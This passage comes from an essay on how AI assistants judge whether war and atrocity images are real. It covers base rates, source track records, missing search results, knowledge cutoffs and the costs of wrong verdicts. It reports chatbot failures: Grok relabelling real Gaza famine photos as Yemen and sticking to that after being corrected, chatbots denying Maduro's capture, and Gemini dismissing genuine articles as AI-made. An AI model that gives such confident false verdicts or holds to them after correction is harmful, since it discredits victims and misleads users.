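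The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects monthly figures from fact-checkers across Europe. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that AI-generated or AI-manipulated content featured in 10% of the fact-checkers' articles in June 2025. By March 2026, the first full month of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the share had doubled to 20% (338 of 1,690 articles), according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts the share at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

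The March figures also limit AI's possible share of the falsehoods about the war. Of the 1,690 articles, 665 were about the war and 338 were about AI content. Even if all 338 had concerned the war, they would have made up only 51% of the war articles, and the true share was lower because some concerned the Hungarian election. At least half of the war articles therefore dealt with something else, such as old photographs that people said showed destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh.

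These shares change quickly with events. After a drop in May, the AI share rose to 15% in June 2026. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to a craze for AI-generated videos of football fans. Only 18 of that month's 1,361 articles were about the war in Iran, so the 15% would be a poor guide to pictures of that war.

### Old pictures with new captions

The largest study of how people mislead with images covers an earlier period. In *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had 83 trained people classify the claims in 135,838 English-language fact checks, and they examined the images behind a large share of them in more detail. Pictures presented in a false context, often unaltered, were the most common kind of misleading image throughout the period with enough data to tell, which ended in November 2023. AI-generated images were very rare until early 2023 and then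 increased sharply.

*Image, Tell Me Your Story!* (2024), a smaller study of fact-checked images, found the same order. Its count of out-of-context images peaked in the summer of 2022, a peak the study links to Kenya's general election and the end of the war in Tigray.

Dufour and colleagues wrote that no major event had yet been dominated by AI-generated misinformation, though one might come. EDMO thinks the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 came close, because AI-generated videos of it were the false content that circulated most widely among its members that month. It suggests that a shortage of real footage may have contributed, partly because Israel had asked people not to share pictures of the places that were hit. If so, censorship can raise the base rate of fakes both by removing authentic pictures and by creating demand for invented ones.

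People still recaption real footage. In the first days of the 2026 war, Chopra (2026) reported for AFP that pro-Iranian accounts were posting old videos to exaggerate the damage from Iran's missiles. In October, Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) examined footage of a six-year-old fire. In an earlier Full Fact trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly called footage of such a fire AI-generated, when only the caption was false.

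A detector can't tell whether an authentic recording has a false caption. Suppose that of 100 viral posts, 10 are AI-generated, 30 are authentic recordings with false captions, and 60 are what they claim to be. A model with Fable 5's error rates would catch all 10 AI-generated posts and accept about 70 of the other 90 as real. About 23 of those 70 would have false captions, so a user who took "real" to mean "true" would be wrong about a third of the time.

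But an assistant can also rely too much on how common recaptioning is. EDMO's March brief reports that Grok told users that real footage of the devastated school in Minab showed an attack on a school in Pakistan or Afghanistan. Grok also mistook a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon for a traditional festival in Spain. Viral war videos are often old footage from somewhere else, so this is an easy guess, but an assistant needs the older copy before it can present the guess as a finding. If nobody can produce that copy, the base rate of recaptioning justifies looking for it but not naming a country.

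### The number nobody has

None of these counts gives the share of fakes among atrocity pictures, because fact-checkers choose claims that look false and matter to the public, so authentic pictures rarely enter the count. Dufour and colleagues also left out fact checks that had not found the claim false. They think fact-checked claims are a reasonable sample of misinformation, but that doesn't make them a reasonable sample of pictures.

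Counting articles also gives extra weight to famous fakes, because if ten organisations debunk one picture, it can appear ten times in a monthly total. When an AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral in March 2023, many organisations checked it separately. Dufour and colleagues found that the average number of fact checks per AI-generated image jumped around then and later fell back to the level of other altered images.

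*Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020) shows how to measure the missing base rate. It examined images from political WhatsApp groups in India, sampling from everything people had shared, some at random and some by popularity. Old images taken out of context made up roughly 34% of the misinformation. We can infer little from that figure about war pictures in 2026, but the same method would work for them. Researchers could draw a random sample of posts that claim to show killings in one war, investigate every one, and report how many were authentic, recaptioned, fabricated or impossible to resolve. The last group would probably be large. They would also have to decide whether to count each picture once or each time someone saw it, since a few popular fakes could make the two results very different.

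Until the base rate is known, an assistant can try several and see whether its conclusion changes. With Fable 5's error rates, an "AI" verdict is more likely wrong than right at a base rate of 5%, but much more likely right than wrong at 50%, so the verdict alone can't support a conclusion. If a satellite image shows fresh graves in the right plot in the right week, the assistant can reach the same conclusion at either rate.

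### How often such killings happen

A second base rate is how often killings of this kind happen in this war, which also affects the share of videos that are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers film themselves killing prisoners ten times in a month, and people post ten fabricated or recaptioned videos of such killings. Half of the videos are false. If the soldiers film 100 killings the next month and the false videos double to 20, the false share drops to about 17%.

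People who doubt atrocity reports sometimes quote a saying that Carl Sagan made famous, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". This is correct in terms of odds, since a claim that starts at 1 to 1,000 needs much stronger evidence than one that starts at 1 to 2. But the starting odds have to come from what is known about the place in the caption, not from the viewer's own experience, which misled Hume's prince into doubting reports of frost. By November 2025, satellite images, survivors' accounts and the fighters' own videos all indicated mass killings in El Fasher. One more report of fighters there shooting captives was horrifying but not improbable, and ordinary evidence of the place and date should have been enough to make it credible.

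A high base rate means that this kind of event is likely, but it doesn't show that a particular video records one. Someone who wants to pass off an old video as new will naturally say it was filmed in a place where killings are already in the news.

Base rates also apply to each part of a claim separately. It was likely that Iraqi forces were killing civilians in occupied Kuwait, but unlikely that they had taken 312 babies out of incubators, because that would have required more incubators in use than the country probably had. An unfamiliar method or an oddly exact death toll still needs its own evidence, even in a war with many documented crimes.

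A report of a war's first atrocity has no earlier cases from that war to support it, and a lack of recorded atrocities may only mean that nobody could get in to investigate. On the first day of the attacks on Iran, there was no recent record of American missiles hitting Iranian schools. An assistant could have drawn on other air wars, in which bombs have hit schools many times, but it should have treated the comparison as loose.

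The parties often dispute this base rate too, so an assistant should say whose figures it is using. When the accounts attacked the photographs of Yazan, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the international system for grading hunger crises, had reported that the worst-case scenario of famine was unfolding in Gaza. It said that at least 16 children under five had died of malnutrition since mid-July. Israeli officials denied that there was a famine, but one of them, the government spokesman David Mencer, told Sky News that there was a "man-made shortage", which he blamed on Hamas. He and the aid agencies disagreed about the cause and about the word famine, but neither position made a photograph of a hungry child in Gaza improbable.

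The high rate of hunger supported the place and date of Yazan's photograph more strongly than any claim about why he was so thin. VRT NWS found too little evidence to establish the exact medical condition of the children in such photographs, though medical experts told its journalists that a combination of illness and malnutrition was likely.

### A source's record

A source's past falsehoods should count, but only as a share of what it has posted. Suppose one ministry posted 200 videos and fact-checkers debunked 10, while its enemy posted 20 and fact-checkers debunked 4. The first ministry has more debunked videos, but its rate is 5% and its enemy's is 20%. Fact-checkers publish how many videos they debunk, but hardly anyone publishes how many each source posted. Even these rates would miss any fakes that nobody had caught.

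An account's rate of false recordings is a poor guide when it has posted only a few. If an account has posted two recordings and both were false, the raw rate is 100%, which is too high to use as a prediction. One remedy is to give every new account an imaginary record that matches its group. If 10% of recordings from similar accounts are false, the account starts as though it had posted ten recordings and one was false. Adding its two actual recordings brings the total to 3 false out of 12, or 25%. An account with 10 false recordings out of 200 would come out at 11 out of 210, or about 5%, because its own long record outweighs the imaginary one. The choice of ten is a judgement, and a smaller number would give the account's own record more weight.

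The past falsehoods should also be of the same kind as the present claim. Cameroon's government dismissed the Zelevet video as fake news and later arrested soldiers over the killings. That is a good reason to give little weight to its next denial of a filmed killing, but weak evidence about whether it fabricates videos. Similarly, a government that habitually lies about its own abuses may publish authentic pictures of what an enemy did to its people, because it has no need to fake them.

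Evidence that a source doesn't control can make the source's record almost irrelevant. Suppose a ministry falsely captions nine in ten of its pictures. If satellite images match one of the captions, and such a match is 1,000 times as probable when a caption is true as when it is false, the odds that the caption is false fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of less than 1%. The satellite images of Minab had this effect on the Iranian government's claim about the place and date of the graves.

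### When a reputation becomes a prejudice

FDD's brief *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026) attributes most of the AI-generated videos of the war to influence networks linked to the Iranian government. FDD is a Washington think tank that is hawkish on Iran. Other reports describe a wider mix of sources. Chopra describes supporters of both sides flooding social media with falsehoods, and Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*, writes that some people posted them to earn money from views.

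Even if FDD is right, its claim is about who makes the fakes. Concluding from it that most videos from Iran are fake would repeat the earlier mistake. Iranians posted many recordings during the war, so the networks could have made most of the fakes and still produced only a small part of all the videos from the country. The conclusion would also be unfair to the Iranians who filmed the January killings, because the government whose networks FDD describes is the one that killed the protesters.

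A ministry or an account can have a track record because it decides what to post. Palestinians, Israelis or Iranians as a whole don't decide together what to post, so a fake by one of them is very little evidence about the next person. The generalisations that ISD found in posts about Gaza, often drawn from a single example, had no base rate to support them. Doubting a picture on those grounds is prejudice, even if the picture turns out to be fake.

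A measured rate would be harder to dismiss. Suppose a careful study found that 15% of war videos posted in one language were fake, compared with 5% in another. Some philosophers think an assistant should still hesitate to use the difference against an individual witness, because a belief that could wrong someone needs more evidence than other beliefs. They call this moral encroachment. Others reply that evidence alone should settle what to believe, and that fairness applies to how people are treated.

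An assistant can avoid most of this dispute by using narrower facts. Language would probably be a proxy for other things, such as whether a post came from an anonymous account or from a network of accounts that copy one another, and an assistant can often see those directly. A post by a named survivor who has a ten-year-old account and other footage from the same street belongs in a different group from a post in the same language by a week-old account. Once the assistant knows these details, the language should add little to its judgement.

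An assistant can check its judgement by swapping the sides. If it would not treat Arsen Ostrovsky's nationality or politics as a sign that he staged his injuries at Bondi Beach, it should not treat a Palestinian activist's nationality or politics as a sign that they staged their injuries in Gaza. If it requires more evidence from one of them, its reason should be something in that person's record or in the recording.

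## Does finding no record count against the evidence?

In 2025, the Tow Center showed GPT-5 a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, and the model labeled it AI-generated. Its explanation, quoted in CJR, was that a "thorough reverse search" had not found the picture in reputable news outlets, and that such a striking scene, if real, "would likely appear in press coverage".

GPT-5 was right that the press would have covered such a scene, but its search missed the published copies. It may not even have run an image search, since it seemed to do so only occasionally in that test.

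People often reason that if something were true, they would have heard about it. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) defends some inferences of this kind, building on five conditions from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Roughly, a source must cover such matters, cover them reliably, have had enough time to report, and have stayed silent. The listener must also be someone who would have received a report if there had been one, a condition GPT-5 did not meet.

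The same idea fits Bayes' rule. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain that missing evidence has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. For a search that looks for a published copy of a picture, the calculation is:

chance of finding nothing if the picture is authentic = 1 − (chance that a published copy exists × chance that the search finds it)

If the picture is fake, the chance of finding no copy from a reputable publisher is close to 100%. Dividing 100% by the result of the formula gives the likelihood ratio in favour of a fake.

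### A bombed city and a town without internet

Suppose one in five pictures of a certain kind is fake. The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how often authentic war pictures leave a record that a search can find.

A user asks about a picture that carries a news agency's credit and supposedly shows the bombing of a large city the day before. If the picture is authentic, there is a 95% chance that a news site has published it. An image-match search would find a published copy 90% of the time, but a search by written description would find one only 10% of the time.

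Another user asks about a photograph of people whom soldiers shot in a town where the government had cut off the internet. Someone carried the phone out of the town before posting the picture. Even if the picture is authentic, there is only a 2% chance that a news site has published it. A text search would find a published copy 20% of the time, and an image match would find one 90% of the time.

| Search that finds nothing | Chance of this result if the picture is authentic | Likelihood ratio for a fake | Probability of a fake, starting from 20% |
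|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed city, image match | 14.5% | 6.9 | 63% |
| Bombed city, text search | 90.5% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Town without internet, text search | 99.6% | 1.004 | 20% |
| Town without internet, image match | 98.2% | 1.02 | 20% |

A failed image match is a good reason to suspect the picture from the city, though 63% is too low for a verdict. A failed text search there means very little. In the town without internet, even a failed image match makes almost no difference, because there is probably nothing to find. If an assistant treated missing coverage from such a town as a sign of fakery, it would help any government that cut off the internet to hide a killing.

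The same reasoning can support a picture that people dismiss as old. Some people might claim that a photograph of graves shows a mass burial in Jakarta in 2021. If it did, search engines would have had years to index earlier copies, so a reverse image search that finds nothing from before 2026 is fairly good evidence against the claim. Finding no newspaper copy an hour after the picture appears is much weaker evidence against the picture.

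### What chatbots' searches miss

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well chatbots find recent news. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC stories in six languages. Four answered more than 90% correctly. On questions from a separate day, average accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points when the researchers removed the answer options.

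More than 70% of the chatbots' errors came from failing to find a relevant source or relying on a different source with different details. When they found nothing useful, the story was usually very local. The missed Hindi stories were often about village incidents or statements by people the English-language press rarely covered. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, partly because the BBC's Hindi service carries more local news. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

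A shooting in a village is a very local story too, and its first reports may appear only in a local language. BBC stories are unusually easy to find online, so a chatbot that sometimes misses them will probably miss a local radio station's reports more often.

Publishers sometimes block chatbots from their sites. Three of the six chatbots, including GPT-5, almost never cited the BBC, although every question came from a BBC story. Suzgun and colleagues think the BBC's restrictions on automated collection of its pages are probably a large part of the reason. The chatbots could often find the same facts elsewhere, but a particular photograph may appear on only a few sites. An assistant that reports finding nothing "in reputable outlets" should therefore say which outlets it could search.

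### When an official says nothing

Silence from someone who would know the truth can also be evidence. Young and colleagues argue that a source who wants to deny an accusation but is reluctant to lie will often say nothing. They asked 325 British participants to judge what a politician's silence implied about a government's tax policy. Participants drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament with no role in finance, and when the politician ignored the question in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street.

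An army spokesman who avoids questions about a video of his own soldiers may be in the finance minister's position. But on the first morning he may not yet know what happened. Some armies also refuse to comment on any ongoing operation, so their silence is equally likely whether the video is authentic or fake.

Silence from witnesses is even harder to interpret. They may have no connection, or may have deleted their footage before reaching a checkpoint. But if an explosion supposedly hit a crowded square in a city with working phones, and only one video had appeared by evening, the lack of others would be a reason for doubt.

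### Events after the knowledge cutoff

A model that cannot search won't remember a massacre that happened, or that somebody invented, after its knowledge cutoff. Its failure to remember therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly one, so it isn't evidence either way. Young and colleagues make the same point with Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun. The teapot is too small to detect from Earth, so nobody would have seen it whether it existed or not.

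Models don't always reason this way. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and pictures from that year, Gemini accused him of generating them with AI and explained what the "dead giveaways" were. It accepted the date after using Google Search.

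The articles were real, so the supposed giveaways cannot have been signs of fakery. Gemini seems to have judged that the events could not have happened, then found faults in the evidence to match. It could do the same with an authentic photograph of a massacre, and the user would see only a list of convincing visual flaws. An assistant can reduce this risk by first checking whether the event has been reported and then interpreting small oddities in the picture.

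### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity said that "credible reporting or official records" did not support the premise, and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

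WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because chatbots are limited by the dates of their training data. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a September 2024 knowledge cutoff. But accurate news reports were already online, and both ChatGPT and Perplexity could search the web.

The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched and answered correctly. CJR argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably failed the first time because it didn't search. CJR considers such a failure a product defect, since the companies advertise search as a way to keep answers current.

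The second test doesn't prove what went wrong in the first, because much more coverage existed by 5 January, and OpenAI had apparently already fixed the error when Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about it. But the correct answer shows that a chatbot with an old knowledge cutoff can avoid a denial by searching.

Chatbots don't search the web for every question because searching takes time and computing power. Software uses a question's wording and context to determine whether to search, and it may skip a search even when the training data isn't enough. The companies don't explain exactly how this works. Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Such a flag can lead the chatbot to use fewer resources on the answer, which may then rely on outdated information.

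Atrocity reports can sound improbable, so if software puts less effort into strange questions, an assistant may be least likely to search when it most needs to. A simple safeguard would be to require an assistant to search before denying any event that could have happened after its training cutoff.

The capture was real, but many pictures of it were fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that a watermark check linked some of them to Google's AI tools. One X user said he had used AI to make a picture of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro. PolitiFact notes that the agents escorting him in authentic images were not wearing fatigues. An assistant that had just learned it was wrong about the capture could easily have overcorrected and accepted these pictures. It needed to judge whether the capture had happened separately from whether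 each picture showed it.

### Instructions for handling unknown events

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026. It tells Claude neither to confirm nor to deny later claims that it can't verify without search, and to direct the user to web search where newer information could change the answer. If Claude followed this rule, it would not call a reported massacre in July 2026 invented merely because it didn't know of it.

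Developers have also added individual facts to prompts. Willison reports that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Another Anthropic prompt mentions the company's suspension of access to two of its models in June 2026, so that Claude doesn't deny it. Such notices work for a few prominent facts, but nobody could write one for every killing in every war, so the general rule matters more.

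### Models that suspect genuine news

A model may still treat new information as suspect when someone gives it that information directly. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave four models 975 passages of market news, some genuine and some fabricated. The models had to classify each passage by itself, with a date but no search tool.

| Model | Genuine news it called fabricated | Fabricated news it caught |
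|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.1% | 100% |
| Average of the four | 45.7% | 97.9% |

The models flagged 97.9% of the fabricated passages but also 45.7% of the genuine news, so a fabricated passage was only about 2.1 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one. If 20% of passages were fabricated, a flagged passage would have only about a 35% chance of being fabricated.

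The models had some ability to tell the passages apart. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. Much of the problem was therefore the threshold they used for calling a passage fabricated. But users rarely know how many items in a group are fake, so an assistant would not normally have this information.

Suspicion also did not protect the models from false information. When asked to make a forecast from a set of articles, they usually relied on the fabricated one. In the simplest setup, they cited the invented event as the reason for 95% of their forecasts and questioned whether it had happened in only 6% of their explanations. They could call an article fabricated when asked, but they seldom raised the question themselves.

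These were articles about markets, so the exact rates may not apply to reports of killings. But an assistant that searches for evidence about a picture may still dismiss a genuine report when asked to judge it, then rely on a false one in its search results because its task is then to write an answer. The assistant should check who published each important report and whether anyone else has independently confirmed it.

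### The Glasgow fire

Grok made both kinds of mistake about a huge fire that destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026. Someone posted a video of the fire on X and claimed it showed Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok repeated this false claim. When another user asked about a real photograph from the scene, Grok repeatedly said it was AI-generated.

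The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Grok first linked the video to debris from Iranian missiles, then identified it as a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv. X's own moderation system already contained a note that the fire was not in Tel Aviv. Grok later apologised for misidentifying the video.

Full Fact matched the video to a clip from Vyro Media that the BBC had also used. It traced the photograph to a street near the station and compared details with other pictures and reports of the fire. Full Fact could make these checks almost immediately because the fire was in the centre of a large British city. If a clinic burned in a town without phone service, there might be nothing to compare a photograph of it with for weeks, and Grok's answer about the photograph could go unchallenged for that long.

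It is unclear why Grok rejected the photograph, but its answer about the video fits another result from Suzgun and colleagues. They gave four chatbots questions with a false detail about a real event, such as the wrong person or date. The chatbots' accuracy was 88% to 96% on ordinary questions but 19% to 70% on these, and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The questions were difficult and designed to mislead, so ordinary users may see fewer errors. Still, an assistant that receives a caption saying "Tel Aviv" should also search for the picture without those words, because if it looks only for fires in Tel Aviv, it may find an unrelated one.

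### What to say in the first hours

A failed search counts more against a picture as time passes after the event. An hour after the bombing in the earlier example, there might be only a 10% chance that a news site has published an authentic picture of it. An image match that finds nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. By the next day, the same result would have a ratio of 6.9. An assistant should therefore say when it searched, and search again if the user returns later.

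When an assistant finds no record, it should also say whether it would expect to find one yet. Suppose a user asks about a photograph of bodies in a town where soldiers cut the phone lines on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning, the assistant could say that it had looked for copies of the picture and for reports in English and Arabic and found neither, but that this was no reason to think the picture was fake because so little information was getting out. If it had not searched, it should say so and leave the missing reports out of its reasoning.

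If there are reports of the killing but no copies of the photograph, the assistant should give the reports and name their sources. It can also say that nobody has yet confirmed the photograph shows the same event. If it finds neither, it can still look for an older copy, which could disprove the caption within minutes. It can also suggest that the user save the post, because it may disappear before investigators can reach the town.

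## Which mistake does more harm, and how the answer should be worded

Even after weighing the picture, the base rate and any missing records, an assistant will sometimes be wrong. How sure it should be before it says "fake" depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Grok's answers about hungry children in Gaza in the summer of 2025 are the best-documented case of an assistant wrongly calling real evidence fake.

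### The Gaza photographs

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Her mother, Modallala, told AFP that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. Aymeric Caron, a left-wing, pro-Palestinian member of the French parliament, posted the picture the next day. When users asked Grok about it, Grok said it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018.

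Amal Hussain was a real child whom Tyler Hicks had photographed for the New York Times, and Euronews (2018) reported that she died days after the picture came out. Grok's answer therefore contained a real name, newspaper and hunger crisis, which made it look researched. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that people shared the answer widely and accused Caron of spreading disinformation. Internet users had already accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation for publishing another of al-Qattaa's photographs of a starving child, after Grok said it was taken in Yemen in 2016.

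Caron replied to Grok with proof of where the picture came from. According to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (2025), Grok responded that its first answer was correct and that the proof concerned "a different photo". It eventually retracted that answer, but repeated the Yemen claim the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed Mariam in Yemen, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

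Grok had been just as inconsistent a week earlier about the photo of the girl pleading for food, which it placed in Iraq. It dated the photo to 10 August 2014 in one reply and 11 August in another, and credited a Reuters photographer, Rodi Said. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees that month, but Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, found no matching picture by him. After users objected, Grok correctly credited the Associated Press on 28 July, but the next day it told someone else that the girl was a Yazidi in Iraq.

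US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs of the toddler Yazan Abu Ful to rebut Benjamin Netanyahu's statement that nobody in Gaza was starving. Grok told a user that the photographs came from a hospital in Yemen, and other users repeated its answer throughout the replies. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake*, traced the photographs to an Associated Press photographer in Gaza. DW found that many people used Grok's mistake about the girl to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

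Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that explaining a mistake to a chatbot doesn't mean it will answer differently next time, because its training hasn't changed. A correction in one conversation may also not affect what the chatbot tells other users. A developer could attach the agency's record to a disputed picture, so every later answer starts from that record.

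### Who each mistake hurts

Wrongly calling real evidence fake hurts the people shown in it first, then whoever recorded or published it. It also helps the people responsible for the suffering deny what they did, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Investigators may lose evidence too, since a user who believes a video is fake has little reason to save it.

Israelis have suffered from this mistake too. In October 2023, Israel's government posted a photograph of what it said was the burnt body of a baby killed by Hamas. The detector AI or Not classified it as AI-generated, but Hany Farid told 404 Media that it showed no signs of AI (*AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*). According to an article in the AI Incident Database, one post with a screenshot of the detector's result drew more than 21 million views. The company later changed the result to "inconclusive",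 explaining that the picture was compressed and had details obscured, but few people who saw the post are likely to have seen the change.

Wrongly calling an image real often hurts the people it is used to accuse. In 2013, people in the Indian district of Muzaffarnagar shared a video that they said showed the lynching of two local boys. The Hindu's *Social media rife with inflammatory material in Muzaffarnagar* traced it to a mob killing in Sialkot, Pakistan, in 2010. Deccan Herald's *UP govt seeks details of cases against MLA Sangeet Som* says the video triggered riots in which more than 60 people died and 40,000 lost their homes. That probably overstates the video's role. BOOM's *Muzaffarnagar riots a case of intelligence failure in more ways than one* describes an official inquiry that listed 14 causes, and the killings of three young men in a nearby village had already set Muslims and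 Hindus against each other.

An assistant that called this video "real" without checking its caption could have helped get people killed in a town that was close to rioting.

Calling a fake image real can also hurt a victim. When four chatbots accepted the forged picture of Arsen Ostrovsky having blood painted on his face, they supported the claim that he had faked his injuries at Bondi Beach. 1News' *'Millimetres from death'* (2025) reports his account of seeing the fake pictures while staff were wheeling him into surgery to remove bullet fragments. Grok's opposite mistake supported the same false claim. AAP FactCheck's *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* describes an article that cited Grok to suggest that an authentic picture of him was fake.

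People disagree about which mistake is worse. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about AI labels on social media in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Of those who answered, 33.6% were more worried about AI images without a label, 17.4% were more worried about real images wrongly labelled as AI, and 47.5% thought the two mistakes equally bad. In earlier discussion groups, a few people had argued that a wrong label on a real photograph is easier to correct because other pictures of the same event will exist. That is true of a football match or a parade, but there may be only one recording of a killing.

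Which mistake does more harm depends on the evidence and how it is used. If a photograph shows a hungry child and isn't used to accuse anyone in particular, wrongly calling it fake is usually worse, because that denies a child's suffering when help could still arrive, while accepting a fake may waste some sympathy or a donation. If a video is used to blame a neighbouring community for a murder that morning, wrongly calling it real may be much worse.

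### How sure to be before saying "fake"

Suppose for a moment that an assistant has to say either "fake" or "real". Let p be the probability that the item is fake, F the harm of a false "fake" verdict and R the harm of a false "real" verdict. Saying "fake" does harm only if the item is authentic, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × F. Saying "real" has an expected harm of p × R. "Fake" is the less harmful answer when

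p > F ÷ (F + R)

If wrongly calling real evidence fake is four times as bad as wrongly calling fake evidence real, an assistant should call evidence fake only when the probability that it is fake is above 80% (4 ÷ 5). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly calling fake evidence real is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

Suppose each of 100 pictures has a 70% chance of being fake, and that wrongly calling a picture "real" does one unit of harm while wrongly calling one "fake" does four. Calling them all fake would misjudge about 30 authentic pictures, causing 120 units of harm. Calling them all real would misjudge about 70 fakes, causing 70 units. A rule of choosing the less harmful verdict therefore rules out "fake", but it would be strange to call pictures "real" when they are probably fake.

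An assistant can avoid this by giving no verdict, but that also does harm, because some users will leave without the help they needed. If that harm is 0.2 units per picture, giving no verdict on the 100 pictures does only 20 units of harm. With these invented figures, the assistant should say "fake" when the probability that a picture is fake is above 95%, say "real" when it is below 20%, and otherwise report the evidence without a verdict. The less harm it does to withhold a verdict, the surer an assistant should be before giving one.

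The rule separates p, which the evidence determines, from F and R, which depend on what someone values and plans to do. People often argue about all three together. An aid worker in Gaza and an Israeli army lawyer may never agree on how bad it is to dismiss an authentic photograph, but they can look at the same agency record and agree that Mariam's picture is almost certainly authentic.

For the same reason, the assistant should report its actual estimate of the probability that evidence is fake, without lowering it to protect victims or raising it to protect the accused. Suppose an editor refuses to publish any video with more than a 5% chance of being fake. An assistant puts the chance for one video at 10% but reports 3% because it worries that real witnesses won't be believed. The editor then publishes a video that she would have held back. If a user has already allowed for the harm to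 disbelieved witnesses, the assistant's adjustment counts that harm twice. Adjusting the number also spoils calibration, since nobody can check whether things called 3% likely happen 3% of the time if the number partly reflects sympathy for one side.

Some users will treat a probability as a verdict, for example by posting a screenshot of "70% likely to be fake" under the word "FAKE". That is a good reason to put the grounds for doubt in the same sentence as the number, where they are harder to crop out, but not a reason to change the number. In most cases, an assistant has no measured error rate from which to calculate a probability, so "probably" with a reason is more honest than a percentage.

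### What verdicts do to belief

The harm a wrong verdict does also depends on whether people believe it. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues ran the headline experiment in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* with 2,159 Americans and ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long out of date. ChatGPT called four of the 20 true headlines false. Belief in those four was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who had to read its fact checks than among people who saw none. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about was 9.12 points higher. Both figures are weak evidence because they come from so few headlines.

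Fact checks written by people did much better, widening the gap between belief in true and false headlines by about 18 points. Nearly all of the increase came from greater belief in the true headlines. Confirming what is true may therefore be the most useful thing a fact check does, and an assistant that only debunks false claims would not provide that benefit.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.1 with web search, in two studies with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in political headlines from one to five, questioned the chatbot, and rated them again. When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point in both studies. When it called a false headline true, trust rose by only 0.45 points in one study and 0.27 in the other.

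This suggests that wrongly calling a true headline fake changes people's trust in it two to four times as much as wrongly calling a false headline real. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people already trusted the true headlines more, so their trust had more room to fall. The chatbot's mistakes also weren't assigned at random, so the headlines it wrongly called fake may have differed in other ways from those it wrongly called real.

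Other research suggests that readers lean towards doubt even before a chatbot answers. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which combines the results of many experiments, found that people doubt true news more than they believe false news. The tendency was about twice as strong when headlines came with pictures. A needless "this may be AI" therefore adds to the doubt readers already have.

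A correct label on an image can still mislead people about the claim it illustrates. In the main experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 social media posts. People rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the images were labeled (84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% without labels). But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. They seem to have taken the lack of a label on a photograph as a sign that the claim was true. A user might well treat an assistant's "not AI-generated" the same way.

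### Teaching doubt without spreading it

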